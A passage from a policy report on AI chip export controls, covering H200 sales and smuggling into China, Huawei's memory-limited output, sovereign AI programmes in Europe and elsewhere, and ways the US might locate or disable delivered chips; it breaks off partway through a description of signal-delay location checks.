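Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, and the US government had approved sales to ten Chinese firms by May. But in July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

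Beijing allowed the first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing issues import licences case by case. The US licences apparently allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these must stay outside the mainland.

By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. If Kessler's testimony was accurate, nearly all of them had arrived since July. Companies can hardly use the chips there because Hong Kong lacks the power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. At 700 watts each, they would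 need 420 megawatts, not counting cooling.

Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China. That is 4% of the one million that the US rule could allow, so Beijing's import policy currently limits purchases much more than US licensing does. If Beijing released the whole stock in Hong Kong, China's capacity would rise by about 15%.

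Chinese officials reportedly want companies to use H200s only for training and to run finished models on Chinese chips. But AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with US export rules. If each card scores just under the 4,800 TPP threshold, three million would equal about 900,000 H100s. The actual figure is probably lower, and some of the cards may never be delivered, but this could become the largest legal purchase so far.

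### Smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number in two ways, from chips that leave legitimate supply chains and from chips on sale in China.

The supply-chain estimate starts from allegations in indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The analysts reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. They then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Their median assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. For example, if 150,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged chips reached China, that rate would imply a total of 600,000.

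The detection rate is mostly guesswork, informed by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives the upper end as 60%.

For the estimate based on the Chinese market, the analysts multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each handles. They assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. They then added about a fifth for chips that do not pass through such sellers.

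The supply-chain method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, the market method gives 700,000, and combining them gives the median of 660,000. At the upper end of the combined range, smuggled chips make up more than half of the capacity in China.

#### How far to trust the estimate

Two cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged total. The larger, at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, concerns $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. The indictment alleges that most of these servers went to China but specifies only $510 million worth. The defendants have not been convicted on the evidence Epoch AI used.

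The other large case is Megaspeed, at about 111,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate is based on about 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited the company in 2025. Grunewald notes that Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Without this case, the alleged total would fall to about 171,000 H100-equivalents. But Grunewald also cites a newer report, based on two unnamed people, that a series of deals worth at least $7.5 billion brought about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. Some of those chips may already be counted in the alleged total.

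Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025) gave a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024. ChinaTalk built its cumulative estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents on that figure, and Epoch AI modelled its market method on the CNAS study. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro charges became public, so another large case could change the totals again.

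Customs records offer a more independent check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, finds a gap of $3.2 billion between the Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade. At the prices in the cases Epoch AI collected, that sum would buy roughly 140,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents. Malaysia alone would then account for about a quarter of the median estimate, which makes a total of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents plausible. Differences in how the two countries classify goods could explain some of the gap.

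Prices suggest that smuggling has not met Chinese demand. According to AsiaOne, by the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is around $100,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, whereas Nvidia was reportedly offering H200s to Chinese buyers for about $27,000 each.

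### Chinese-made chips

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the computing power of China's domestically designed chips. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is second with about 70,000 H100-equivalents, followed by Cambricon, Hygon, Baidu and several smaller companies.

Many of these chips are only partly Chinese-made. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, found processors made by TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before US controls on them took effect in December 2024.

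Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with a combined capacity of 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia should sell about 5.9 million chips, with a combined capacity of 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the extremes of the confidence intervals.

#### Why memory is the tightest limit

Huawei is using several kinds of memory in 2026 because it cannot get enough of the best kind, so the table divides its production by memory type. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips. The last column converts those estimates to H100 equivalents, counting each 910C as about 0.76 of an H100 and each newer Ascend 950 as about 0.5.

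| Chip | Source of memory | Number | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and smuggled stacks | 430,000 | 325,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |

By this calculation, about two-fifths of Huawei's computing output this year depends on foreign memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

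The gap between the two companies depends on how much usable memory each has and how much computing power each gets from a gigabyte of it. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable memory as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and its chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte:

73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

For 2028, Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow to 11-fold as China's main memory maker, CXMT, expands. But Nvidia's next chips should increase its advantage per gigabyte to ninefold:

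11 × 9 ≈ 100

If Huawei relied on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even if it also obtained ten times its domestic supply in smuggled memory in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Huawei's output compares better with Nvidia's in memory bandwidth, which can matter more than arithmetic for running models. Epoch AI expects the total bandwidth of the Huawei chips made with Chinese memory to rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

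#### Why chipmaking equipment also matters

China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it must draw fine circuits in several passes with older equipment. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold lead through 2030, because China probably will not have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

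The limit already shows in Huawei's designs. The Ascend 950 contains two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C had two of about 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the dies smaller because larger ones are more likely to contain defects, and Huawei now relies more on SMIC than on dies from TSMC. The smaller dies give the 950 less arithmetic power than the 910C.

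SMIC seems to have enough factory capacity, though. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast in 2025 that SMIC would soon stop being the bottleneck for Ascend production. This fits Epoch AI's finding that memory currently limits the number of chips, while equipment mainly limits how good each one is.

The think tank CFR reached a similar conclusion using assumptions that favoured Huawei. CFR estimated that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its computing output would fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia's chips are improving quickly.

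### What Chinese chips can do in practice

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how far China's largest sites lag behind American ones. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to identify the cooling units on its buildings and estimate how much computing equipment those units could support. They combined that estimate with Huawei's chip sales and concluded that about 113,000 Ascend chips were in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000.

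Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Only two of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site's computing equipment has 170 megawatts of power. That is about three times as much per H100-equivalent as the world average implied by Epoch AI's January figures. China can supply the extra power but cannot easily make more chips, so electricity does not seem to be the main problem. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

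A site this size can still handle large training runs. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 81,000 H100s about two weeks at their theoretical peak. Huawei's chips would take longer in practice because their less mature software leaves more of their capacity idle.

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, has had mixed results with Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In December 2026, however, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported. Running a finished model is still less demanding than training one.

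Training on Chinese chips may also be becoming practical. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. Horinger is good evidence about how much computing capacity Huawei can build, while DeepSeek's use of the 950 is better evidence that developers can use this capacity commercially. China could therefore have very capable AI services and still be far behind in total computing power.

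### What Washington can still do

The US government's main power over legal purchases is to stop issuing licences. Ending H200 sales would have little immediate effect on the mainland because Beijing admits so few of the chips, but it would matter much more if Beijing relaxed its limits. Washington could still do little about the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which are already on Chinese territory.

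Enforcement against smuggling could make a larger difference. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025, more than half of what Huawei will make in 2026. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so US authorities have to intercept them before they arrive. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that on 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List, so suppliers need licences to sell them controlled goods.

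US control depends partly on other governments' cooperation. Under US pressure, Malaysia introduced permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025. In October 2026 it intercepted servers worth $12.2 million (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). The seizure was useful, but its value was less than half a per cent of the gap in the trade data. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found from Chinese government records, trade data and company records that restricted chips were still reaching China.

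The US government's remaining control over Chinese-made chips comes from restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment, which need the cooperation of South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. The memory restrictions should have more effect from 2027, once Huawei has used up its stockpile, if smuggling stays limited.

### Do controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Jensen Huang and other critics of the controls argue that restricting American chips pushes China to develop its own and wastes a chance to keep it dependent on American technology. Huawei's sales give this argument some support. The company expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, on orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Without the controls, these customers would probably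 have bought more from Nvidia.

The controls may also improve Huawei's software. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading AI developers use it intensively and expose its weaknesses. Epoch AI suggests that Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei now that they have a strong reason to make Ascend chips work. Better software would attract more users, who would find more problems for Huawei to fix. This has not happened much so far, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

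But higher demand does not by itself produce more chips. Chinese factories can barely keep up with Huawei's existing orders, and extra revenue cannot quickly make up for the memory and lithography machines they lack. Controls on finished chips may therefore push China to try harder to make its own, but controls on memory and equipment limit what it can produce. The argument that controls backfire is much stronger against a policy that restricts chips but lets China buy the tools to make them.

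China's response to the H20 and H200 also weakens the case for relaxing controls. When the US allowed sales of these chips, China restricted imports to protect its domestic industry. Earlier US controls may have contributed to this policy, but China now seems determined to reduce its dependence on American chips whether or not it can buy them.

Rhodium Group modelled how many times more computing capacity would be installed in the United States in 2030 than would be available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

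| US policy | If China's chip production grows slowly | If it grows successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive, with rentals through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement, with no H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

If strict enforcement caused China's chip production to succeed, the projected US lead in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as under a permissive policy with slow Chinese growth. Controls would leave the United States worse off by 2030 only if they sped up Chinese production even more than this. These projections come from one research firm and depend heavily on how fast Chinese factories can expand.

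The self-sufficiency argument is more persuasive for the years after 2030. Epoch AI calculates that if China's memory production grew 18-fold by the end of 2030, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, 14 to 20 times its 2026 output. Huawei also plans to stack layers of processor circuits, which would partly compensate for SMIC's older equipment, but the first Ascend chip built this way is not due until 2030. If these plans succeed, the US government will lose much of its influence over the growth of Chinese capacity, and the controls will have delayed that loss by some years.

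## Sovereign capacity outside the United States and China

Dozens of governments outside the United States and China are paying for their own AI computing capacity, usually under the label "sovereign AI". Much of this capacity could keep running if the US government objected to it, but almost none of it could expand, because its owners depend on American chips.

### A strict test and a weak test

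A data centre passes the weak test if it is in the country that relies on it and a company or public body from that country runs it. To pass the strict test, it must also have a source of chips for which the US government cannot require a licence. For EU projects, any member state counts as local.

The strict test covers what the US government could require as well as what it requires today. A Japanese-run cluster of H100s in Osaka therefore passes the weak test but fails the strict one, even though Japan currently needs no licence.

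Capacity that passes only the weak test would probably keep running in a dispute with the United States, because Washington would have no American operator to instruct. Washington could still cut off repairs and software updates, and the operator would need chips that pass the strict test to keep adding capacity.

At most about 9% of the world's AI capacity passes the weak test. That figure covers all capacity outside the United States and China run by companies from neither country, plus a little that Chinese companies run abroad. The true figure is somewhat lower because some of these companies operate outside their home countries, as the British company Nscale does in Indonesia. If this group got no new chips, its share would fall below 4% within a year at current growth rates.

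Europe has about 5% of the world's AI capacity, down from 6% or 7% in early 2025, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future in AI. The 5% includes sites that American companies run. If they run about half of Europe's capacity, as they seem to elsewhere outside the United States and China, only about 2.5% of the world's capacity is in Europe and run by European operators.

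### The EU's gigafactories

In July 2026 the EU invited bids to build and run up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres for European companies, researchers and public bodies. Four would have at least 75,000 accelerators each and three at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). All seven together would therefore have at least 600,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee already has about 550,000, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

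The plan is to raise €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors, DW reports. Only about €1 billion of EU money was firm when bidding opened, and the EU expected member states to match it. The rest depends on the next long-term EU budget. Governments will pay mainly by promising to buy computing time, which gives investors a guaranteed customer. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (Open Future, 2026) cites a European Commission estimate of at least €4–5 billion per site. At that price, seven sites would cost €28–35 billion, so the €30 billion budget leaves little room for overruns.

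Bidding closed on 12 November. The EU will choose the winners in early 2027 and expects them to start operating within 18 months, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). If all 600,000 accelerators were Blackwells, they would equal about 1.4 million H100s, or 3.6% of today's world capacity. If world capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, the same chips would make up about 0.7% of it by autumn 2028. Chips twice as powerful would raise that share to a little over 1%.

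The gigafactories could pass the weak test if European companies run them. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a bid by Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton. None of the five is American, though Nscale is from outside the EU. Some US rules would still apply to their site. Nscale rents chips to ByteDance and Tencent elsewhere, and under the November 2026 remote-access rule the consortium would need a US licence to do the same at this site on any scale.

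The gigafactories are unlikely to pass the strict test, because their chips will almost certainly be American (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). Bidders may use hardware from Europe or "like-minded" countries (CDE Almería, *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*), but the Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure supplies (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*). Having three suppliers protects Europe against one company's prices or delays, but not against a US export rule, because all three are American.

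#### The proposal for a 15% share

In late November 2026 the EU's special envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of world computing capacity to 15% by 2030, EUbusiness reported in *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy*. The gigafactories would contribute very little to this. Europe 2031 forecasts world AI capacity of about 370 gigawatts in 2031, and its growth rate for that year implies about 300 in 2030. A 15% share of that would be 45 gigawatts. Europe will have only about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026, and the seven gigafactories at their minimum size would add roughly one more.

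Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs nearly $40 billion. At that price, the missing 43 gigawatts would cost about $1.7 trillion, more than 50 times the gigafactory budget. Europe 2031 finds about 21 gigawatts of existing and announced capacity for 2031, and some of the announced projects will probably fail.

Reaching 15% would not make the capacity sovereign either. Europe 2031 describes a more ambitious future in which Europe reaches the same share in 2031, partly by persuading American AI companies to build there. Sites that those companies ran would give European governments territorial authority over more chips, but they would fail even the weak test because the US government could still give orders to the operators.

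### Programmes in five other countries

National programmes in Japan, South Korea, India, Britain and Canada have so far installed few chips compared with large American companies. The chip counts in this table come from announcements by governments, operators and Nvidia, and the power figures come from Europe 2031. Some of the plans are firmer than others.

| Country | Installed in a leading programme | Planned | Main chip supplier |
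|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 6,128 H200s in the public ABCI 3.0 supercomputer | More state-subsidised cloud capacity | Nvidia |
| South Korea | 1,536 H200s used for SK Telecom's national model | Over 260,000 chips for government and industry, announced in October 2025 | Nvidia |
| India | About 38,000 chips in the IndiaAI programme in early 2026 | 20,000 more; private sites totalling 5 gigawatts | Nvidia, with some AMD and others |
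| Britain | 5,448 GH200s in the public Isambard-AI supercomputer | 20-fold growth in public AI capacity by 2030 | Nvidia |
| Canada | University clusters of hundreds of chips each | Sites totalling 3.6 gigawatts | Nvidia |

The listed chips in Japan, South Korea, India and Britain total about 51,000, or roughly 0.1% of world capacity if each counts as one H100. Most of the 9% that might pass the weak test must therefore be in commercial data centres and larger state-backed projects such as those in the Gulf.

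ABCI 3.0 and Isambard-AI pass the weak test because public research institutions run them at home. So does most of India's programme, which pays domestic cloud companies to rent out chips cheaply. Other cases are less clear. Tanner and colleagues report that the South Korean conglomerate SK Group and Amazon's cloud business announced a $5.1 billion AI data centre in Ulsan. If Amazon runs the cloud there, the US government can give it orders.

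Of the five programmes, South Korea's, with 260,000 chips, would make by far the biggest difference. If the chips are all Blackwells, they have the computing capacity of about 620,000 H100s, or 1.5% of today's world total. They would also make South Korea much more dependent on Nvidia. None of the five programmes passes the strict test.

### The CNAS Sovereign AI Index

The broadest survey of sovereign AI programmes is the *Sovereign AI Index*, which the think tank CNAS launched in April 2026. It includes a project only if it has material government support, an explicit national purpose, and real investment in computing infrastructure, models or data. The researchers look for a document such as a law, contract or agreement, and for a contribution such as money, land or computing time, rather than just a press release about a "strategic partnership".

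The index covers projects announced or launched since December 2022 and leaves out the United States and China. The minimum public contribution is $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and data. If a project's budget is secret, the researchers judge whether it receives public resources and whether its scale is substantial. Infrastructure must be in the country or region it serves.

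CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counted 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, but 40% of those countries had only one. India had the most, with 11. The ten largest spenders accounted for about 90% of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. The original version of the count listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, written by one of the count's authors.

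A project can be in the index without passing the weak test, because CNAS requires a local site but not a local operator. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion "Sovereign AI Cloud" is an Oracle service with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The index also gives that project the same weight as a French one with 112 AMD chips, so its percentages describe how governments organise projects, not who controls the world's chips. Its investment totals combine announced plans with money already spent.

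The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August, the most encouraging trend for advocates of sovereignty. CNAS finds no foreign partner for roughly half of the projects added in 2026. But a project may list no foreign partner only because its developers have not chosen the chips yet. For example, the entry for 1HealthAI, a planned Spanish supercomputer, lists only Spanish and EU partners and does not specify the accelerators. Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects in the index, probably an underestimate for the same reason.

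The customs data put 82% of frontier AI computing power in the United States and China, which leaves 18% for all other countries. CNAS's figure of 90% would leave them 10%, but it comes from the outdated May 2025 cluster dataset.

### Accelerators from outside the United States

The strict test requires a country to have an accelerator whose supply the US government cannot interrupt. Europe has almost no such accelerators. *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure*, a European Commission presentation (Ceccarelli, 2026), puts the EU's dependence on foreign AI hardware at about 100%. Companies in several countries design alternatives, but designing a chip at home removes only one of the ways it depends on the United States.

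#### Huawei

Huawei's Ascend comes closest to being an AI chip outside US control. No American company designs it, and Huawei can ship it without seeking US approval. Chinese companies are already trying to sell complete systems abroad. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that Zhipu AI offers Chinese models on locally installed hardware to governments in countries such as Malaysia and Kenya.

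BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world risks breaking US export law, because Huawei probably made them with American technology. A Malaysian cloud company could ignore that warning if it wanted nothing else from the United States, but it would be taking a serious commercial risk if it also hoped to buy Nvidia chips.

Huawei also has few chips to spare. If it exported a tenth of its 2026 output, all foreign buyers together would get about 88,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.2% of world capacity. Ascend chips pass the strict test in practice, though it is unclear whether they pass in law. But buyers would need Beijing's permission instead of Washington's, and would depend on Beijing for replacements.

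#### South Korea, Japan and Europe

South Korea has the best prospects for sovereign capacity outside China because Samsung makes both advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory. Samsung manufactures accelerators for the Korean designer Rebellions, while another Korean designer, FuriosaAI, uses TSMC. But Samsung's factories contain American machines, so the foreign direct product rule can cover their output. Korean developers still prefer Nvidia chips for large training runs. SK Telecom trained its national model, A.X K1, on Nvidia H200s even though Rebellions belongs to the consortium behind the model.

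The Japanese company Preferred Networks designs MN-Core accelerators, which TSMC has manufactured. Japan's government is backing Rapidus, a new chipmaker that aims to start mass production in 2027. Rapidus could end Japan's reliance on Taiwanese factories for some advanced chips, but its manufacturing process comes from the American company IBM.

CSET names two French chip designers, VSORA and Neurxcore. VSORA relies on TSMC. European designers also need chip-design software, nearly all of which comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. Siemens is German, but it entered this business by buying an American company and still does much of the development in the United States.

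A small accelerator with a TPP below 1,600, about a tenth of an H100's, can avoid the current licence rules. A country could run modest models on such chips, though it would need ten or more to match one H100 and would lose efficiency connecting them. These chips still fail the strict test, because BIS could lower the threshold or restrict the machines that make them. No accelerator from outside the United States and China currently passes that test.

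### Strategies for dependent countries

#### Full independence

A fully independent country would produce its own chips, memory, data centres and models. Data centres are comparatively easy to build. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion. Chip factories cost far more. TSMC's planned investment in Arizona had reached $165 billion by 2025, and those factories will use imported machines.

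The main objection is that money alone cannot buy this independence within a useful time. China has a huge domestic market and has spent years and enormous sums on the effort, but it is still far behind. Even the United States has not achieved it. A smaller country that tried would probably spend most of its technology budget on chips that were already out of date when they arrived.

#### Pooled capacity

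Countries can instead share the cost of large facilities. Supporters of EuroStack, a plan for common European digital infrastructure, want about €300 billion over ten years, according to Tanner and colleagues. At Woodward and Rogoyski's price, that would buy eight to nine gigawatts if Europe spent all of it on AI data centres, though the plan does not call for doing so.

Pooling gives members access to clusters that few could afford alone, but it does not change where the chips come from. A shared data centre therefore passes the weak test at best. Politics can also reduce the gain in scale. The EU expects its gigafactories to be in at least seven member states, although 600,000 chips at one site would be better for training a very large model than the same number spread across seven.

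#### Managed interdependence

Tanner and colleagues recommend "managed interdependence", which accepts some foreign dependence and tries to limit the damage it can do. Under this approach, a government identifies where it depends on others, buys from several suppliers and insists on common standards so that it can switch between them. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, likewise considers complete sovereignty unrealistic for most countries, but argues that they need not simply depend on the United States or China.

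Relying on foreign suppliers costs a country much less than building everything at home, but the suppliers may demand political concessions. Under a 2024 agreement between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, for example, G42 owned the physical infrastructure while Microsoft controlled operations. The UAE got advanced computing capacity quickly but gave up much of the control that a local operator would have had.

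The usual objection is that American assurances may not last. CNAS (2026) observes that many countries are hedging against the possibility that Washington will change its rules or use their dependence against them. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, because the US government could deny access to GPS in a crisis. Written promises of continued access have probably become harder to trust since June 2026, when foreign customers lost access to Anthropic's best models in one evening.

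*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) adds that companies selling "sovereign" products get to define the word. It compares these deals with twentieth-century oil concessions, under which foreign companies controlled land and production in formally sovereign countries. The comparison is imperfect because oil companies wanted a resource from the host country, while AI companies are selling one. But it suggests asking, for each deal, how much technology and skill the local partner will have when the contract ends.

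#### Local control of running models

The cheapest strategy is to leave frontier training to others and run finished models on local machines. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the infrastructure costs tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language costs a few million more, and a team to test and maintain the systems costs tens of millions a year.

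This works with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Kimi K3, a large Chinese one, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5,600 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Forty H200s are just enough to hold one copy and would cost about $1.1 million at $27,000 a chip, though serving a whole government would take many more chips. Smaller models can also be good enough. Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, which it does better than one of Meta's models.

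The main objection is that a country using open-weight models stays behind the frontier, which matters most in cyber defence. British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network to break into. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. Defenders who rely on Kimi K3 could face attackers with better tools. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that governments may restrict open-weight models, as the US government was reportedly considering for Chinese ones in July 2026. They advise countries to keep their own copies of the weights and their own machines to run them.

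## Whether chips already delivered can be located or switched off

The US government has no known way to remotely switch off an AI chip in a foreign data centre. It can punish people who break its rules, withhold new chips and support, and sometimes find out roughly where a chip is. These powers mostly depend on the cooperation of companies or governments abroad. The US would not need that cooperation if chips stopped working unless their owners kept renewing a permit, but no AI accelerator on the market works this way.

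| Route | Does it exist? | How fast would it take effect? | Whose cooperation does it need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence conditions and inspections | Yes, for chips sold under licence | Weeks to months | Operator and host state |
| Penalties for later transfers | Yes | Days for a trade ban, often years for a fine or conviction | Host state, unless the offender has business in the US |
| Withdrawing updates, support and parts | The legal power does, but there is little experience of using it on AI chips | Months to years | Chip designer, server makers, repair firms |
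| Location verification | Partly, in Nvidia's software | Seconds to check a chip, months to act on the result | Chip designer and operator |
| Built-in disabling | No | Possibly days or weeks | Chip designer and manufacturer |

### Conditions, inspections and penalties

A licence condition binds only a buyer who needed a licence, which leaves out most companies in Japan and Europe.

Where there are conditions, BIS can send officers to check that the hardware is where the buyer said it would be, if the host government consents. Under a BIS policy from October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on a public list of buyers it could not verify, and after another 60 days it can move the company to the Entity List. The full penalty takes about four months and affects the company's future supplies, not the chips it already has.

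BIS also has few people for this work. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls the bureau's resources "extremely constrained". Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists cheaper checks that officials could introduce within about a year. Even a well-staffed audit can be inconclusive, as Nvidia's search for Megaspeed's missing chips showed.

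US authorities have reportedly also hidden tracking devices in some server shipments. According to I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, they usually put the devices in the packaging, though in one 2024 case some were inside the servers. These trackers can expose a smuggling route, but one in the packaging can't locate the server after someone unpacks it.

Penalties apply more widely than licence conditions because US export law still covers a chip after it is sold. A company that resells controlled chips without permission risks prosecution, a fine of up to twice the value of the deal, or a ban on dealing in US goods. An operator risks the same penalties if it switches a large cluster to Chinese customers without the licence that the November 2026 remote-access rule requires.

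BIS can impose a temporary trade ban within days, but fines take much longer. The American disk-drive maker Seagate sold drives to Huawei without licences until September 2021 and did not agree to a penalty, of $300 million, until April 2023. Seagate also had American customers and bank accounts, which gave it strong reasons to settle that a small trading firm would lack.

BIS first has to learn about the transfer. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed unanimously in May 2026, would pay people who report illegal exports, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). Rewards could work well because moving thousands of servers involves many drivers, warehouse staff and accountants who could report it.

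### Withdrawing software, support and spare parts

The US government could bar Nvidia and the server makers from supporting a particular customer. The law already restricts servicing unlawfully exported chips, although BIS told bona fide operators in May 2026 that they could continue for now. For chips that arrived lawfully, the government would need a new rule or an order to the supplier.

Withholding Nvidia's software updates would affect delivered chips slowly, because a chip does not need to contact Nvidia to run and its owner can keep using the software already installed. Over time the owner would miss security fixes and improvements for new kinds of model. However, Nvidia distributes much of its software so widely that a determined customer could probably get later versions from someone else.

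Hardware failures would not bring a cluster down quickly either. While Meta was training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips or their memory caused roughly 200 interruptions in 54 days. If every one of them had been a dead chip, which is too pessimistic, the cluster would have lost about 8% of its chips a year:

(200 ÷ 16,384) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 8%

An operator with no replacements would still have more than four-fifths of its chips working after two years. Networking and cooling parts fail too, but an operator can salvage parts from idle machines. Independent repairers can also help. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing Nvidia chips that US rules had barred from the country.

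The closest precedent for withdrawing support from a data centre is from October 2022, when new US rules barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories. American equipment makers pulled out engineers within days, yet the factories kept producing chips. Losing support would probably disrupt a data centre even less at first, because it is much easier to maintain than a chip factory.

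### Locating a chip by signal delay

The satellite signals that could be used to locate a chip are weak inside a data centre and fairly easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper on the subject, instead recommends a method based on signal delay, which is much less precise but harder to fool.

The method uses trusted "landmark" servers in known places:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a random number.
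2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied.
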